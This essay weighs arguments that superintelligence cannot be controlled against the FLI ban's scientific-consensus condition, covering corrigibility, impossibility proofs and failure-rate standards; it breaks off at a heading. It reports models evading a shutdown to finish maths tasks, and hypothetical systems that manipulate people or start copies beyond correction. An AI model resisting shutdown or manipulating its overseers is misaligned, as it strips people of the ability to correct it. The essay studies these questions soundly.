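# Claims that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and what they mean for a ban that lifts on scientific consensus

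## The condition for lifting the ban and the claim that it cannot be met

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo every human at nearly every kind of thinking. Many leading AI companies have said they want to build it within a decade. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that has campaigned on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014, released a public statement calling for a ban on that work until two conditions are met. One is broad agreement among scientists that the work will be done safely. Some researchers argue that nobody could ever control a superintelligent system. If they are right, scientists will never have good grounds to agree, and a ban that appears temporary will in practice be permanent. Whether the ban would be permanent depends on what the condition requires and how strong the arguments for impossibility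 are.

### What the signatories asked for

The signed text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one 30-word sentence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that is not lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. The statement does not define "safely" or "controllably", and it is unclear how much the second adds to the first.

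A short preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess engine that no human can beat falls far short of this, because chess is one task. So does a system that only equals the best human in every field. The institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, under which superintelligence outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and translation but managed people badly might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. The stricter definition has the better claim to govern the ban because it appears beside the sentence that people signed.

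The signatories are unusually mixed. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI also signed. More than 700 people had signed by launch day, according to the Agence France-Presse wire report *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (SpaceDaily, 2025). The counter on the Statement's site later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition.

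Signatories of the statement expect different things from it. Russell wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of what scientists must work out in order to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which assumes that they might succeed. The actor Stephen Fry described superintelligence as a power that humans could "by definition" neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, no honest scientist could ever join the consensus that the statement asks for, whereas Bengio's view leaves research to do and allows the ban to end if that research succeeds.

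The 2025 ban has no end date, so its length depends entirely on the two conditions. By contrast, the institute's open letter of March 2023 asked companies for a six-month pause on more powerful models. O'Brien notes that none of the major companies heeded it.

Both conditions are necessary, since the ban is "not lifted before" they are met. If scientific consensus never forms, the ban stays in place however enthusiastic the public is. The wording also doesn't guarantee that the ban will lift once both conditions hold. Public support can be measured by polls and votes, and it may follow scientific opinion. In a US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The scientific requirement, or consensus condition, is the one that might never be met if the impossibility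 arguments are right.

The later *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles that the institute and many other organisations endorsed that March, calls for consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely and controllably, where the Statement has "will be done". "Can" concerns only whether a safe method exists, while "will" also concerns whether developers will use it. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence but the leading company declined to pay for it, the Declaration's condition could hold while the Statement's failed. If no safe method is possible, both conditions fail, so changing the verb does not avoid an impossibility argument.

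### The claim, and the inference from it

The uncontrollability claim is that no one could reliably control or verify any superintelligent system, whatever methods people later invent. Verifying a system here means establishing in advance how it will behave.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued both that advanced AI cannot be controlled and that it cannot be verified with certainty. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that the control problem has no solution and that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which Yampolskiy considers inadequate when human extinction is at stake. His earlier *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) argues that whatever verifies an AI system must itself be verified, and so on without end. It also argues that more computing power can raise the probability that a proof or program is free of error,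 but never to 100%.

Combine the claim with the consensus condition and a short inference follows.

1. The ban lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.
2. No one can build superintelligence controllably.
3. So the ban never ends.

A ban of this kind is worded as temporary but is de facto permanent, because nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. This need not trouble a person who believes the second premise, since someone who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled has good reason to want a lasting ban. Yampolskiy's endorsement of the Declaration is therefore consistent with his view. But others who support the wording, including the legislators in Britain and the United States who introduced bills against superintelligence in September 2026, may be choosing a permanent ban without meaning to.

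The inference has a gap, though, because the first premise is about what scientists agree on and the second is about what engineers can do. Scientists have sometimes agreed on things that were false. Concluding that the ban never ends therefore also requires assuming that scientists will not broadly and mistakenly agree that someone can control a superintelligence. This assumption is reasonable, but if it failed, the ban would lift on a system that nobody could control, which is a much worse outcome than a ban that lasts too long.

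An impossibility argument can also prolong the ban if enough scientists believe it, even if it is wrong. If control is possible but a sizeable minority of scientists find such an argument convincing, consensus fails to form and the ban stays. It is unclear how large that minority would have to be, because the Statement sets no threshold for "broad" and gives no body the job of declaring that the condition is met.

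### Two meanings of "impossible"

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about controlling superintelligence, who noticed that the word "impossible" has two uses. It can mean that there is a mathematical proof that something cannot happen, given certain axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used it in the second sense.

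If people merely do not know how to control superintelligence, the ban lasts until they learn, which may take ten years or three hundred. A proof that control is impossible would make the ban permanent, as long as the proof's axioms are true of the systems that people might actually build. Yudkowsky also pointed out that calling safe AI impossible in principle is a claim about every possible design, including the ones nobody has thought of, so a single working counterexample would refute it. People once made a similar claim about heavier-than-air flying machines, and working airplanes refuted it.

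Public statements often shift from one meaning to the other. In the institute's press release, Hardin keeps to the weaker one, writing that leading experts warn that "we do not know how to control superintelligence". *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an article in Scientific American, presents "We now know there is no solution" as settled fact about the control problem. It supports this with Yampolskiy's finding that people cannot understand how AI works now, or predict what it will do. That finding is a good reason to be careful with present systems, but people's current inability cannot show that no future method will work.

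Yampolskiy says he aims to show the stronger kind of impossibility, using rigorous argument and, where he can, mathematical proofs. He also complains, with some justification, that researchers work on the control problem without first showing that it has a solution, whereas computer scientists ordinarily check whether a problem belongs to a known unsolvable class. But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove that it is impossible, and he concedes in the same paper that nobody can yet say with confidence whether the control problem is solvable, unsolvable or something in between. That concession is hard to reconcile with his statement, about a page earlier, that the problem is not solvable.

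Yampolskiy concentrates on what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself into more capable versions, because a solution for the hardest case would also cover the easier ones. But a proof that the hardest case cannot be controlled would not show that the easier ones cannot be. He grants that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. The Statement's definition of superintelligence does not mention self-improvement, so at least some of the systems it covers may be among these intermediate cases.

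### The halting problem, and what a checker can do

Computer science has impossibility results of the strong kind, and several arguments about AI draw on the most famous one.

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer. For example, a program might take a number, stop if it is zero, and otherwise subtract one and check again. Given 3, the program stops after three subtractions. Given −1, it never stops, because each subtraction moves the number further from zero.

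A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every program in finite time. We can decide whether a program has more than 100 instructions by counting them, but whether a program will ever stop on a given input is undecidable. Computer scientists call this second question the halting problem. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

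The British mathematician Alan Turing published the underlying result in 1936. The modern textbook proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a procedure H correctly reports, for any program and any input, whether the program stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H reports that the program stops, D runs forever, and if H reports that it runs forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about it, so H is wrong about D and no such procedure can exist.

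No future ingenuity, human or artificial, will get around this. But the proof rules out only a single procedure that handles every program, and particular programs may be easy, as the countdown is. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) draws on computability theory, the field that grew out of results like Turing's, to argue about AI. The distinction between every program and a particular program matters a good deal in judging such arguments.

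It matters first for checkers, which are programs that read other programs and approve or refuse each one. To keep the example simple, "safe" here means only that a program stops on the input it receives.

A sound checker never approves an unsafe program. The simplest one rejects every program, which makes it useless. A complete checker approves every safe program. The simplest one approves every program, including the countdown from −1. Nobody can build a checker that is sound, complete and always gives its verdict in finite time, because it would be equivalent to Turing's H.

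Engineers can still build a conservative checker, which is a sound checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are in fact safe. For example, it could approve a program only if it contains no instruction to go back to an earlier line. Such a program must stop, because it has finitely many lines and the computer passes each of them at most once. The checker can apply this rule by reading the text once, but it will reject the countdown from 3, which is harmless. A second rule could approve any countdown that begins from a positive whole number, and further rules could admit more programs. But however many rules are added, any sound checker that always finishes will reject some programs that do stop. Turing's proof does not settle whether anyone could write a superintelligent system that such a checker would approve.

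## Deciding what "controllably" adds to "safely"

Whoever judges whether the consensus condition holds must first decide what "controllably" requires. If it requires only a working off switch, an argument that nobody could direct a superintelligence's decisions is irrelevant. If it allows for rare failures, an argument that no off switch is perfectly reliable is irrelevant too. The impossibility arguments are therefore strong against only some readings of the word.

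### Four readings of one word

The Statement asks for consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably". This could mean that:

- people can stop the development at any point;
- people can shut down and correct the finished system;
- people direct the finished system's decisions;
- the development is safe, with "controllably" there only for emphasis.

Grammatically, "controllably" more likely describes a development process that people can stop. "It" refers to "the development of superintelligence", since development, unlike a superintelligence, is something people do. A laboratory could meet this condition by training a system in stages and letting outside inspectors halt the work at any stage. Prince Harry also wrote about the course of the work in his note supporting the Statement, where he said the test of progress is "how wisely we steer".

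But this reading is weak on its own. A laboratory could have the power to stop at every stage, choose not to, and finish with a system that nobody could stop. "Done safely" also usually covers the result. A surgeon who says she did an operation safely means that the patient came through it, not just that she could have stopped halfway.

Most of the other evidence concerns the finished system. Hardin paraphrases the demand as a ban until "the technology is reliably safe and controllable". The notes he collected from signatories are mostly consistent with this. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore opposed machines "that nobody knows how to control", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked for "controllable AI tools". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports the organiser's polling from that month,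 describes a majority who oppose developing human-level systems until someone can prove them "safe and controllable". None of these sources explains what controlling the system would consist of. The word could hardly mean less than being able to switch the system off and correct it.

The case for a stronger demand, that people direct what the system decides, comes mainly from the Statement's preamble, where the Future of Life Institute lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" separately from human extinction. If loss of control were bad only because it might kill people, there would be little reason to list it separately. Its place beside freedom and dignity suggests the drafters meant people's control over their own affairs. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official, wrote in his note that people must control technology and not let it control them.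 But the preamble also lists "disempowerment", which is nearly the same as losing control, so it isn't a careful inventory.

Some readers have treated "controllably" as adding nothing to "safely". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", and Bengio's note mentions only safety. The second word could be there for rhythm, as in "safe and sound". However, lawyers usually presume that every word in a legal text adds meaning, and a 30-word sentence has little room for redundant words. The poll report by the organiser, the Future of Life Institute (2025), also separates the two ideas, describing people who would allow development only after "confirming it can be controlled and made safe".

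The evidence best supports reading "controllably" to mean that people can shut down and correct the finished system. A stronger reading, that people must be able to direct its decisions, is plausible. The least likely reading is that the word only adds emphasis. But the wording is loose enough that a certifier could defend any of the four readings.

### Safety without control, and control without safety

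Reading "controllably" as emphasis would matter little if every safe system were controllable and every controllable system safe. Neither is true.

Suppose that a superintelligence runs the world's hospitals, farms and power grids so well that nobody goes hungry and most people live to a hundred. It ignores every vote to change its policies because it judges, correctly, that the changes would cause deaths. Many people would call this system safe, but nobody controls it. *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, describes a similar future, in which "only a faint illusory glimmer of human choice would remain". Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that losing control to an AI means that people are no longer in charge, which need not be a catastrophe.

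*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a small formal example of the same thing. A developer trains a chatbot to keep a person talking for as long as possible, which may or may not benefit the person. One possible policy is to manipulate the person and then do the opposite of whatever they ask. In the model, a chatbot following this policy still works out what the person really values, so it shuts down whenever it should. The person gets the right outcome even though the chatbot does not obey requests to stop.

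Conversely, a superintelligence could be fully controlled and still be unsafe. If it does whatever its operator asks, the operator could ask for a new pathogen. Some researchers nevertheless think that obedience is the best route to safety. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, argues for an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world should be. He expects any values that developers put into a system, even good ones, to become distorted as it improves itself. Harms may be right about that, but his design makes everyone's safety depend on what the operators ask for.

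In his note, Bengio calls for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether because their goals are wrong or because someone misuses them. Such a system would have to refuse some orders, so its operator would not fully direct it. If a certifier reads "safely" as Bengio does and "controllably" as complete direction by the operator, no system could meet both requirements. The conflict eases if a legislature or a court is in control, since a system that refuses a criminal's orders may be following the law. Yampolskiy uses the conflict as part of his case for uncontrollability, writing that "neither option provides control and safety", but he is asking for complete control and complete safety.

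### Four ways for a car to stop

Yampolskiy separates four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car takes the order almost literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it tries to follow the order with some common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it acts on what it thinks the passenger hopes will happen, so it guesses that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

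At each step, the car's behaviour depends less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. This need not make the passenger less safe. The most obedient car stops in the middle of a motorway, and it is probably the most dangerous. Yampolskiy himself says people should not want a machine that follows orders precisely, because orders can be ambiguous or contradict each other. Proving that explicit control fails would therefore rule out a kind of control that hardly anyone is asking for.

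The four kinds also don't specify whether the passenger can overrule the car, which a certifier needs to know. A car that drives to the rest stop might obey if the passenger tells it to stop immediately instead, or it might keep going. Even the car that heads for the gym could have a brake pedal. Yampolskiy assumes that it doesn't, since he describes delegated control as the AI being in control. But a system that normally acts on its own judgement and always yields to a correction would satisfy the demand for shutdown and correction, even though people would direct few of its decisions.

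von Wendt and Ellen, who summarised Yampolskiy's paper for the forum LessWrong, report his view that implicit and aligned control trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either". One reader of their summary replied that this deals with two extremes and waves away everything between them, and that the arguments turn on unusual meanings of the key words. The objection is a good one if "controllably" means that people can switch the system off and correct it. It is weaker if the word means a guarantee, because Yampolskiy's claim is precisely that nobody can give one.

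### Corrigibility

Researchers' more exact term for a system that people can shut down and correct is "corrigible". MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced work by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, applies it to a system that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. But almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems will prove fewer of them if someone turns it off.

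Soares and his co-authors set four requirements in the 2015 version. A corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. The last requirement matters because a system could obey an order to shut down after starting a copy of itself that would not obey one.

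Carey and Everitt turn part of this into mathematics. They consider a single request to shut down and call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient. If the person requests shutdown, the system and anything that it has built shut down with probability 1.
2. It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that the person requests shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, in expectation, than stopping.
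3. It is cautious. Shutting it down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level that Carey and Everitt set at zero.

The condition of caution closes a loophole. Without it, a system that had taken over every ventilator in a hospital could promise to stop when told to and never have to do so, because no sensible person would give that order.

They prove that any system that meets the three conditions has an expected value to the person of at least zero. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the system to stop and it does, so the result is the same as shutdown. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown. So on average the system does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

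The proof shows that the definition gives real protection, but not that anyone can build a system that meets it. Carey and Everitt reported in 2023 that no known algorithm made systems accept correction across plausible toy examples. The definition also allows some manipulation. They describe a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, which a vigilant person would let continue because the cure outweighs the harm. People could turn this system off whenever they wanted, but it would still steer some of their decisions, so being able to shut a system down is not the same as directing it.

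A certifier could also ask for less than full corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks only that a system shut down on request, and not try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. In other cases it may resist.

The choice between these definitions changes how to interpret an experiment Thorstad discusses. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A model that gets round a shutdown to finish its maths is not corrigible by the 2015 definition,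 but the test shows almost nothing about corrigibility in Thorstad's narrower sense, because no catastrophe was at stake. Thorstad also notes that clearer instructions on how to shut down removed the resistance in a follow-up with three leading models.

### Meaningful human control

If "controllably" means that people direct the system's decisions, the most developed definition of such control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners in that debate agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they didn't agree on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it.

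They call one of them tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results so far are not enough. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but relied on snow in the background and so would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the army is responsible for how it is used, while its commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then no one meets the condition, so no one has meaningful control.

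Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. This is useful for judging superintelligence, because a person who approves thousands of decisions a second is not really deciding anything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee effective oversight of systems that work far faster than people.

Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants and she understands what it will do, so it is under meaningful human control even though she is using it to commit a crime. They also leave open whose reasons the system must track, so a certifier would have to choose among candidates such as designers, operators and legislators.

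This definition is more vulnerable to impossibility arguments than corrigibility is, because it requires someone who can understand the system's capabilities and possible effects. If no human could ever understand a superintelligence that well, tracing fails however well the system behaves. By contrast, a person can use an off switch without understanding the machine, though knowing when to use it takes some understanding.

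### Certainty or a tolerated failure rate

A certifier must also decide how reliable safety and control must be. Yampolskiy wants certainty because he thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human existence is at stake. Some signatories write in similar terms. In the notes Hardin collected, Wolfsthal says nobody should release the technology until its developers know it "cannot escape human control".

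Engineers rarely work to that standard. Designers of large passenger aircraft aim for each kind of catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators accept this because the risk is tiny and flying is useful, and nobody concludes that safe aircraft are impossible because some risk remains. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise say that someone certifying meaningful control may need a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system responds to the world.

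At least one signatory has explicitly rejected certainty as the standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writes that the risk should be "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". He doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and compares the task to reducing other risks to acceptable levels. The policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, objected to it because he read the condition as "until proven safe" and could not see how existing research could proceed under it. The sentence both men were responding to does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

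The aviation figure cannot simply carry over to superintelligence. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators learn from it, whereas a failure of superintelligence might kill everyone. A per-hour limit also allows more failures as more copies run. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a single AI system would run for about 114,000 years between failures on average. A million copies running around the clock would log nearly nine billion hours a year and have about nine failures in that time. If even one such failure could end human life, a certifier would need a far stricter limit, probably one on the total risk from all copies over many years.

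An argument that some failure is always possible is enough to show that a standard requiring certainty can't be met. If the standard allows some rate of failure, however low, the argument must show that failures will be more common than that, or that nobody could ever have good grounds for believing they are rare enough. The table marks where each kind of argument could apply.

| What the condition demands | With certainty | With a tolerated failure rate |
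|---|---|---|
| Development that people can stop | Could bite late in development, once developers are running a system that might resist or escape. | Could bite only if dangerous abilities usually appear too suddenly for people to stop in time. |
| A finished system that people can shut down and correct | Could bite if no one can rule out every case of resistance or deception. | Could bite if resistance must be common, or if no one can show that it is rare. |
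| A finished system whose decisions people direct | Could bite if no one can fully understand or verify the system. | Could still bite, because a lack of understanding would affect most decisions and not just a few. |
| Safety alone, with "controllably" as emphasis | Could bite if no one can prove that the system will never do serious harm. | Could bite if serious harm must be too frequent, or if no one can show that it is rare. |

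## Five questions to put to any impossibility argument

An argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled might correctly prove something that nobody cares about. It might also rest on an assumption that is false of the system a laboratory wants to build. Scientists and engineers have met many impossibility claims before, and the misleading ones have tended to mislead in the same few ways. A certifier can look for these by asking five questions:

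1. What does the argument prove, and about which systems: all of them, some of them, or the one proposed?
2. Are its premises true of the proposed system?
3. Does the result survive if people accept a small failure rate, or let a checker refuse doubtful cases?
4. Does it prove too much, so that it would also rule out things people already do safely?
5. Who has checked it?

### Every program, some program, or this one

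The computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting copies of itself, sometimes in altered form. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he proved that no procedure can always tell from a program's text whether that program is a virus. His proof works like Turing's for the halting problem. Given any supposedly perfect detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own text and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. The detector would then be wrong about that program.

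This shows that every detector misjudges at least one program, but it may be a different program for each detector. Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. His example was a virus whose first line is always 1234567, which a computer can stop by refusing to run any file that begins with that line. He added that an attacker could get round this defence by changing the line to 123456.

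The question of whether a single program is a virus is always decidable. If one detector always answers "virus" and another always answers "not a virus", one of them is right about that program. We may not know which, but Cohen's theorem does not show that we can never find the evidence or proof to tell. Other results cover some programs, rather than just one or all of them. Later researchers described a type of virus that evolves to contain a copy of the detector, and showed that no error-free detector can catch it.

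Companies sold antivirus software anyway. A typical scanner searched files for patterns found in known viruses, and its makers added patterns as new viruses appeared. Cohen had suggested that people might accept many false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and that people should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

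Summaries of a proof are often broader than the proof. The abstract of *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports "the infeasibility of viral defense in large classes of systems", and a reader who stopped there might think antivirus software was pointless. To avoid this mistake, a certifier needs a logician or theoretical computer scientist who can restate the argument's conclusion in one sentence beginning "For every" or "There is".

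### Whether the premises are true

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the odds of each possible result of a measurement. Some physicists have thought that particles have properties nobody has observed, called hidden variables, which determine each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that many physicists took as proof that hidden variables are impossible.

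Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace von Neumann's conclusion to four assumptions. The faulty one is that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average must equal the sum of their averages, even when nobody can measure the two together.

Electron spin shows what is wrong with this. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity that is the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions. Measuring it takes a separate experiment, which always gives √2 or −√2, about 1.41 or −1.41. Over many electrons, the averages do add up. But if hidden variables fixed all three results for each electron, and those results also had to add up, then two numbers that are each +1 or −1 would have to sum to 1.41 or −1.41, when they can only sum to −2, 0 or 2.

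So hidden variables are impossible if the assumption holds for electrons with the same hidden variables. But the evidence supports it only for the mixed collections of electrons that physicists measure. The German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, and the physicist John Bell made the same point in 1966 without knowing of her work. David Bohm had already published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952.

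Dieks (2018) disputes this history in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, arguing that von Neumann claimed to exclude only those hidden-variable theories that keep the basic structure of quantum mechanics, and that Hermann and Bell misread him. On this view, the rule about averages merely defines what a sum means when nobody can measure its parts together. Mermin and Schack reply that another of the four assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule is a further assumption, which could be false. Their reply seems right, but a certifier can learn from Dieks's account too, in which the proof was sound and other people exaggerated its conclusion.

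Bell also proved a better theorem, which required averages to add up only for quantities that people can measure together and still ruled out hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. Then he questioned one of its assumptions, that a measurement's result does not depend on what else is measured with it. Bohm's theory violates that assumption. So finding a false premise in an impossibility proof may not make everything people hoped for possible, because someone may find a better proof that rules out most of it.

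Checking the premises requires people who know the proposed system in detail, which for superintelligence means the engineers who would build it. They can ask what would have to change if each premise were false. Hermann and Bell, for example, found that quantum mechanics did not need von Neumann's rule for hidden states.

### What is left when the demand is relaxed

Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must all agree on whether to record a transfer. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no method can guarantee a decision if even one computer might crash without warning. The result surprised people because the proof assumes a network that delivers every message correctly. But it also assumes that computers and messages can be arbitrarily slow, that the computers have no synchronised clocks,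 and that no computer can tell whether another has crashed or is only slow.

The proof is by contradiction and has two steps. The first shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes open. If none did, the computers' initial votes would always fix the outcome. We could then take votes that lead to recording the transfer and change them one at a time until they lead to discarding it. At some point, changing one computer's vote would change the outcome. But if that computer crashes before sending any messages, the others receive no information about its vote, so they must reach the same decision either way.

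In the second step, Fischer and colleagues show that the outcome can stay open. From any position in which both outcomes are possible, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave both outcomes possible. If it does this for each message in turn, every message arrives, no computer crashes, and the computers never decide.

The proof shows that every method has at least one endless run, but not that endless runs are likely. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989), a survey by one of the three people who proved the result, mentions Michael Ben-Or's way around it, which uses randomness. In a simplified version with three computers, each flips a coin whenever they are stuck, and they decide if all three coins match. The chance of a match is one in four. The chance that they are still undecided after 20 rounds is (3/4)²⁰, or about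 0.3%, and after 50 rounds it is below one in a million. The coins could in principle disagree forever, but the probability of that is zero.

Another way around an impossibility result is to change a premise. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer assumed that delays have a limit, although nobody may know it in advance. The paper won a prize from the distributed computing conference DISC, and according to the prize citation (2007), it gave practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems". The computers in these systems never make conflicting decisions, but they may have to wait for the network to settle before deciding anything. This is a good trade for a bank, because a delayed transfer does much less damage than contradictory records. People judging an AI system could look for a similar trade, in which the system sometimes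 stops working but never does something catastrophic.

Fischer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they had not shown such problems to be unsolvable in practice. But Lynch (2025) recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that database designers had been arguing informally that their methods for this problem were correct, and the theorem implied they were wrong. The designers had to say more exactly when their systems would work.

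A checker can also avoid a theorem's limits by refusing doubtful cases. Some organisations let their computers run only programs on an approved list. This blocks Cohen's contradictory program without anyone having to decide whether it is a virus, though it also blocks a lot of harmless software.

A low failure rate is reassuring only if nobody is looking for the failures. Delays on a bank's network are mostly accidents, but people who write viruses look for what detectors miss. A detector that misjudges one program in a million could still miss every new virus if attackers write only programs of the kind it misjudges. If a superintelligence is trying to get past its checkers, a failure rate measured on ordinary programs is a poor guide to how often they will catch it. (Coin flips hold up better, because even someone who controlled every delay on the network could not predict them.) Answering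 this question therefore takes security engineers, who are used to opponents, as well as reliability engineers, who measure accidental failures. Neither group can settle how much risk the public should accept.

### Whether the argument proves too much

One of Yampolskiy's arguments that AI cannot be controlled uses the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys it has done as it was told, so no AI can carry out every order literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge in their 2021 survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, that the proof applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to people's control of themselves.

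A sergeant could shout "Disobey!" at a soldier with the same result, yet armies control their soldiers well enough to function. The argument therefore rules out a kind of control that nobody has over anyone. A superintelligence would differ from a soldier in being far cleverer than whoever gives the orders, and that may well be important. But if the case for uncontrollability rests on this gap in intelligence, it needs separate evidence, which the paradox doesn't provide.

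Definitions can also be too broad. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and programmers often use a compiler to produce its own next version. Cohen noted that a compiler used this way counts as a virus under his definition. A law against everything that met the definition would ban a routine and useful practice.

Some impossibility claims pass this test. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine any machine claimed to run forever, or any attempt to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. The Academy had received worthless solutions for decades, and it noted that the search for perpetual motion had ruined families. It didn't have proofs for everything it refused. Physicists established the conservation of energy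 in the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved only in 1882 that nobody can square the circle. But the Academy's refusal held up, since nobody has managed either task.

The conservation of energy stops people from building a machine that produces more energy than it takes in, because the law holds for every machine anyone has tested and even a tiny surplus would break it. Inventors therefore cannot get round it by aiming for a smaller surplus. The law does allow every machine that people already use. Watermills, windmills and clocks take their energy from falling water, wind, or a spring or weight that someone has to wind up.

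The proof about circles matters to far fewer people. A builder who wants a square with the area of a circle one metre across can use the value of pi to ten decimal places, and the sides will be wrong by less than the width of an atom. Only someone who insists on an exact construction with a straightedge and compass has to give up. Impossibility results usually don't stop people in practice, because most people can make do with something slightly different from what the proof rules out. They do stop people when the premises are true and the proof rules out every version of the goal worth having. A certifier is in the same position as the person who insists on an exact construction if the consensus condition demands certainty, but may be closer to the builder if it allows a small enough risk.

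This question takes less mathematics than the others. Answering it requires people such as officers, programmers and safety regulators, who know what already works in the fields an argument would affect.

### Who has checked the argument

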